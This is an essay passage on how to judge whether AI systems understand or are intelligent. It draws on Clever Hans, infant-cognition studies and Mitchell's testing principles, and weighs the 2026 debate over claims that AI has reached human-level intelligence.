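Block also tells a story about a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second. Jones waits for the first grandmaster's move, plays it against the second, and then plays the second's reply against the first. His play looks brilliant because the grandmasters are really playing each other.

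Jones is a better guide to real cases than the lookup table is, because a different test would expose him. We would learn nothing from more games of the original kind, however many he won or drew, but a single game against a single opponent would be enough. No question a judge could ask within the hour would expose Block's machine, because Block stipulates that it answers every one sensibly.

Researchers who study animals and infants face this problem all the time, since they can't ask their subjects to explain themselves. The investigators of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, first suspected that his trainer was signalling to him. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts that Hans could also perform with the trainer absent, which made a hoax unlikely and helped to convince the experts. Removing the trainer was a real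 control, but it tested the wrong alternative explanation, as this table of conditions shows.

| Condition | Prediction if Hans does arithmetic | Prediction if Hans reads the questioner's face | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer absent | Right answers | Right answers | Right answers |
| Questioner doesn't know the answer | Right answers | Wrong answers | Wrong answers |
| Questioner's face hidden | Right answers | Wrong answers | Wrong answers |

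The lower two conditions are Pfungst's. Suppose that a horse that could do arithmetic would be right 90% of the time, and that a horse that read faces would be right 10% of the time by luck when it had no cue. One wrong answer to an uninformed questioner is then nine times as likely if Hans reads faces as if he does arithmetic, and three independent wrong answers in a row are 729 times as likely. A thousand more right answers to informed questioners would not have changed the odds, because they are equally likely under both explanations. The main weakness of a headline score is that it can rest on an enormous number of answers and still not distinguish the explanations that matter.

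Pfungst also tried to suppress his own expressions and couldn't. Hans still read the answers from his face.

Controls rule out only the explanations that researchers have thought of. In 2007 J. K. Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a wooden circle with eyes that was trying to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Given a choice between the two shapes, almost all the infants reached for the helper. The researchers controlled for a preference for upward movement and for lifelike objects, and concluded that infants prefer those who help.

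Five years later, a group led by D. Scarf noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, in the scene with the hinderer, the infants preferred the hinderer. When it bounced in both scenes, the infants split evenly. Hamlin replied in 2015 that details of the new scenes might have hidden the circle's goal from the infants. In 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the original study with many more infants and found no significant preference. It took several teams 17 years to get from a striking result to a fairly solid negative one. Few AI benchmarks get anything like that scrutiny before a newer model replaces the one they tested.

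### Mitchell's six principles

Melanie Mitchell, who tells both stories, has drawn six principles from this research for testing AI. She set them out in a lecture in late 2025 and again in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026):

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human traits in other things. A monkey that seems to be smiling happily is terrified.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design controls for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.
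3. Vary the questions. If "abc" changes to "abd", then "pqrs" should change to "pqrt". But in an alphabet where *t* and *u* have swapped places, the answer is "pqru". When Mitchell and Martha Lewis reordered the alphabet, people did about as well as before, while the GPT models of the time did much worse.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a good result.
5. Separate competence from performance.
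6. Study the errors, and publish negative results.

An average score meets none of these conditions by itself. Researchers can do the further work needed to meet them, and some have, as in the studies of altered mathematics problems and of the rules behind ARC answers.

The fifth principle applies to failures as well as successes. Hans performed well without being competent at arithmetic. The psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that infants under about nine months don't know that hidden objects still exist, because they don't search for a toy under a cloth. Many later researchers think that younger infants do know this, but forget the toy or can't coordinate the movements needed to get it. Mitchell gives a similar case from AI. In 2024 Hu and Frank found that the probabilities some fairly small language models assigned to sentences distinguished grammatical ones from ungrammatical ones, but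 the same models did badly when asked which sentences were grammatical, a question that takes more than knowledge of grammar to answer.

Both errors can occur in a single study, as when models drew correct ARC grids from unintended rules and wrong grids from correct rules. Millière and Rathkopf's warning about anthropocentric bias concerns the second error. But anyone can blame the test for a failure, so that explanation needs evidence too. The best evidence comes from removing the suspected obstacle, as the experimenters did when they let o3 run code on the ARC images.

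### Whether behaviour already suffices

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 commentary in Nature by four researchers at the University of California San Diego, argues that existing evidence is enough to answer yes (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). Daily Nous quotes its central argument that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. The researchers say that no single test is decisive but the evidence accumulates, and that we should judge machines the same way.

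Chen and colleagues use three levels of evidence, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for their university. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second includes winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues judged that frontier models had reached the first two levels, and the proofs of the following autumn arguably reach the third. They add that intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike brain. They also don't think that making things up disqualifies a model, because people have false memories too.

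They at least say what would count as evidence. In September Jensen Huang of Nvidia declared that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, had arrived, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said something similar. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, test or threshold.

The argument from other people is good because it treats behaviour as evidence without relying on behaviourism. Some of the definitions around it are weaker. Chen and colleagues start from the idea that a system is generally intelligent if it can do nearly every cognitive task that a person can. Maudlin objects that a big enough lookup table could do any such task through a keyboard. Chen and colleagues also say that having a world model requires only the ability to answer questions about what would happen if circumstances were different,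 but Block's machine could answer those questions without a model of anything. The Othello-GPT researchers had better grounds for crediting their system with a world model, since they changed its internal representation of the board and saw its moves change to match. Chen and colleagues could meet both objections by treating these abilities as signs of intelligence instead of definitions.

Maudlin's more important objection is that we judge other people by more than their behaviour, because we also know that they are human and have ordinary human brains. He compares this with judging an apple in a shop. A glance is normally enough to tell that it grew on a tree, but not if you know that many people have been working hard to make things that look like apples. Similarly, companies work hard to make language models answer as people do.

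This still lets us credit other people with understanding, and it explains why the same answers can justify more confidence in a person than in a machine. In the invented example, passing a test raised a model's chance of understanding from 20% to 80%. If you were 90% sure that a student understood the subject, the same result should make you over 99% sure. If the model also passed a second, independent test of the same quality, its chance would rise to over 98%. A low starting point is therefore a reason to ask for more evidence, and for tests on which models can't use the same shortcut twice, rather than a reason to ignore the results.

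Maudlin seems to go further. When another commenter asked whether excellent results alone could ever be enough, he said no and cited the lookup table. His conclusion doesn't follow, because the table shows only that good output doesn't guarantee intelligence, and nearly all evidence falls short of a guarantee. By his own account, we infer intelligence from behaviour as the best explanation, and sufficiently varied results could make the other explanations very poor.

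### Similar answers from different processes

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that Chen and colleagues had confused good performance on tests with intelligence. They argue mainly that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from those without, and could do it with pictures they had never seen. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

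They also cite a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings even when the uncertainty was stated in the input.

This is a good reason to distrust matching answers, but it is also behavioural evidence. The researchers found the difference as Pfungst did, by looking at cases where the two processes should lead to different behaviour. Quattrociocchi and colleagues nevertheless write that behavioural similarity alone gives "no insight" into whether the processes behind it support judgment or reliable generalisation. Taken literally, this means we could not learn from a conversation whether another person has good judgment. They could answer, with Maudlin,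 that we know other people are built like us. But then our conclusion would depend on shared biology, and we could conclude nothing about Block's Martians, however long we had lived with them. The claim is much more plausible if it is only about similar scores on a fixed test.

Their other main argument is that current models lack the flexibility and reliability that AGI originally meant. That is a claim about what models can do, so better models could overturn it, and parts of it already look dated. They played down AI's mathematical results as searches through existing techniques, on problems that might have stayed open because few people cared about them. That lack of interest can't explain why the Riemann hypothesis stayed open. Their complaint about reliability has held up better, because the best models still fail some easy questions.

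*AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature (Vannacci, 2026), raises a different objection to the comparison with other people. We don't fully know how human minds work, so we have no rival explanation for what people say. We do have one for language models, because engineers built them to predict tokens. Vannacci thinks this explanation is sufficient, and that a claim of intelligence would require behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

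But engineers can know how they trained a model without knowing how it works, as the Othello experiments showed. Leon Bergen, one of the four San Diego researchers, says in Johnson's article that "we do not understand why we were successful". Under Vannacci's standard, people would also lose their claim to understanding if neuroscientists one day explained human speech completely in terms of cells and signals, because that explanation would be sufficient without mentioning understanding. That would be strange, since a full account of a mechanism may be an account of how something understands.

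### The ascription fallacy

Da Pelo and colleagues focus on the "ascription fallacy", the mistake of using theories about people to explain a system's answers, rather than on machine intelligence in general. They think this mistake is easy to make with Centaur because the model was trained to match people's choices, so a good match is no surprise.

They compare most AI systems to an aeroplane, which flies but doesn't explain how birds fly. To judge whether a system could help explain human thought, they use a scoring scheme called the Minimal Cognitive Grid. A system scores points for covering many kinds of task and for matching people's accuracy, errors and response times. Half of the total score depends on structure, meaning whether the system works the way theories of human cognition describe. They think neither structure nor behaviour is enough on its own.

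For the two-step task, with its spaceships and aliens, the structural part has three equally weighted requirements. The system should adjust its estimates after each reward, plan using the odds that each spaceship leads to each planet, and have a memory like a person's. Da Pelo and colleagues split the memory requirement in two. Centaur gets a sixth of the structural marks because it can keep earlier events available, but it gets nothing for the other half because it lacks the human limit of holding only three or four items in mind. It fails the first two requirements because its weights don't change during the task and, in their view, it has no explicit representation of the odds.

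That last verdict is open to doubt. Their reason is that Centaur produces each prediction in a single pass through the network, but Othello-GPT does the same and still represents the board. Only examining Centaur's activations could show whether it has learned something similar about spaceships.

Deducting marks for too good a memory makes sense if the aim is to model people, but it would make no sense in a test of whether something thinks. A person who could hold thirty items in mind would lose the same marks, and Block's Martians might lose nearly all of them. The argument doesn't deny understanding to ordinary people, because they fit theories based on people, but it provides no evidence about other kinds of mind.
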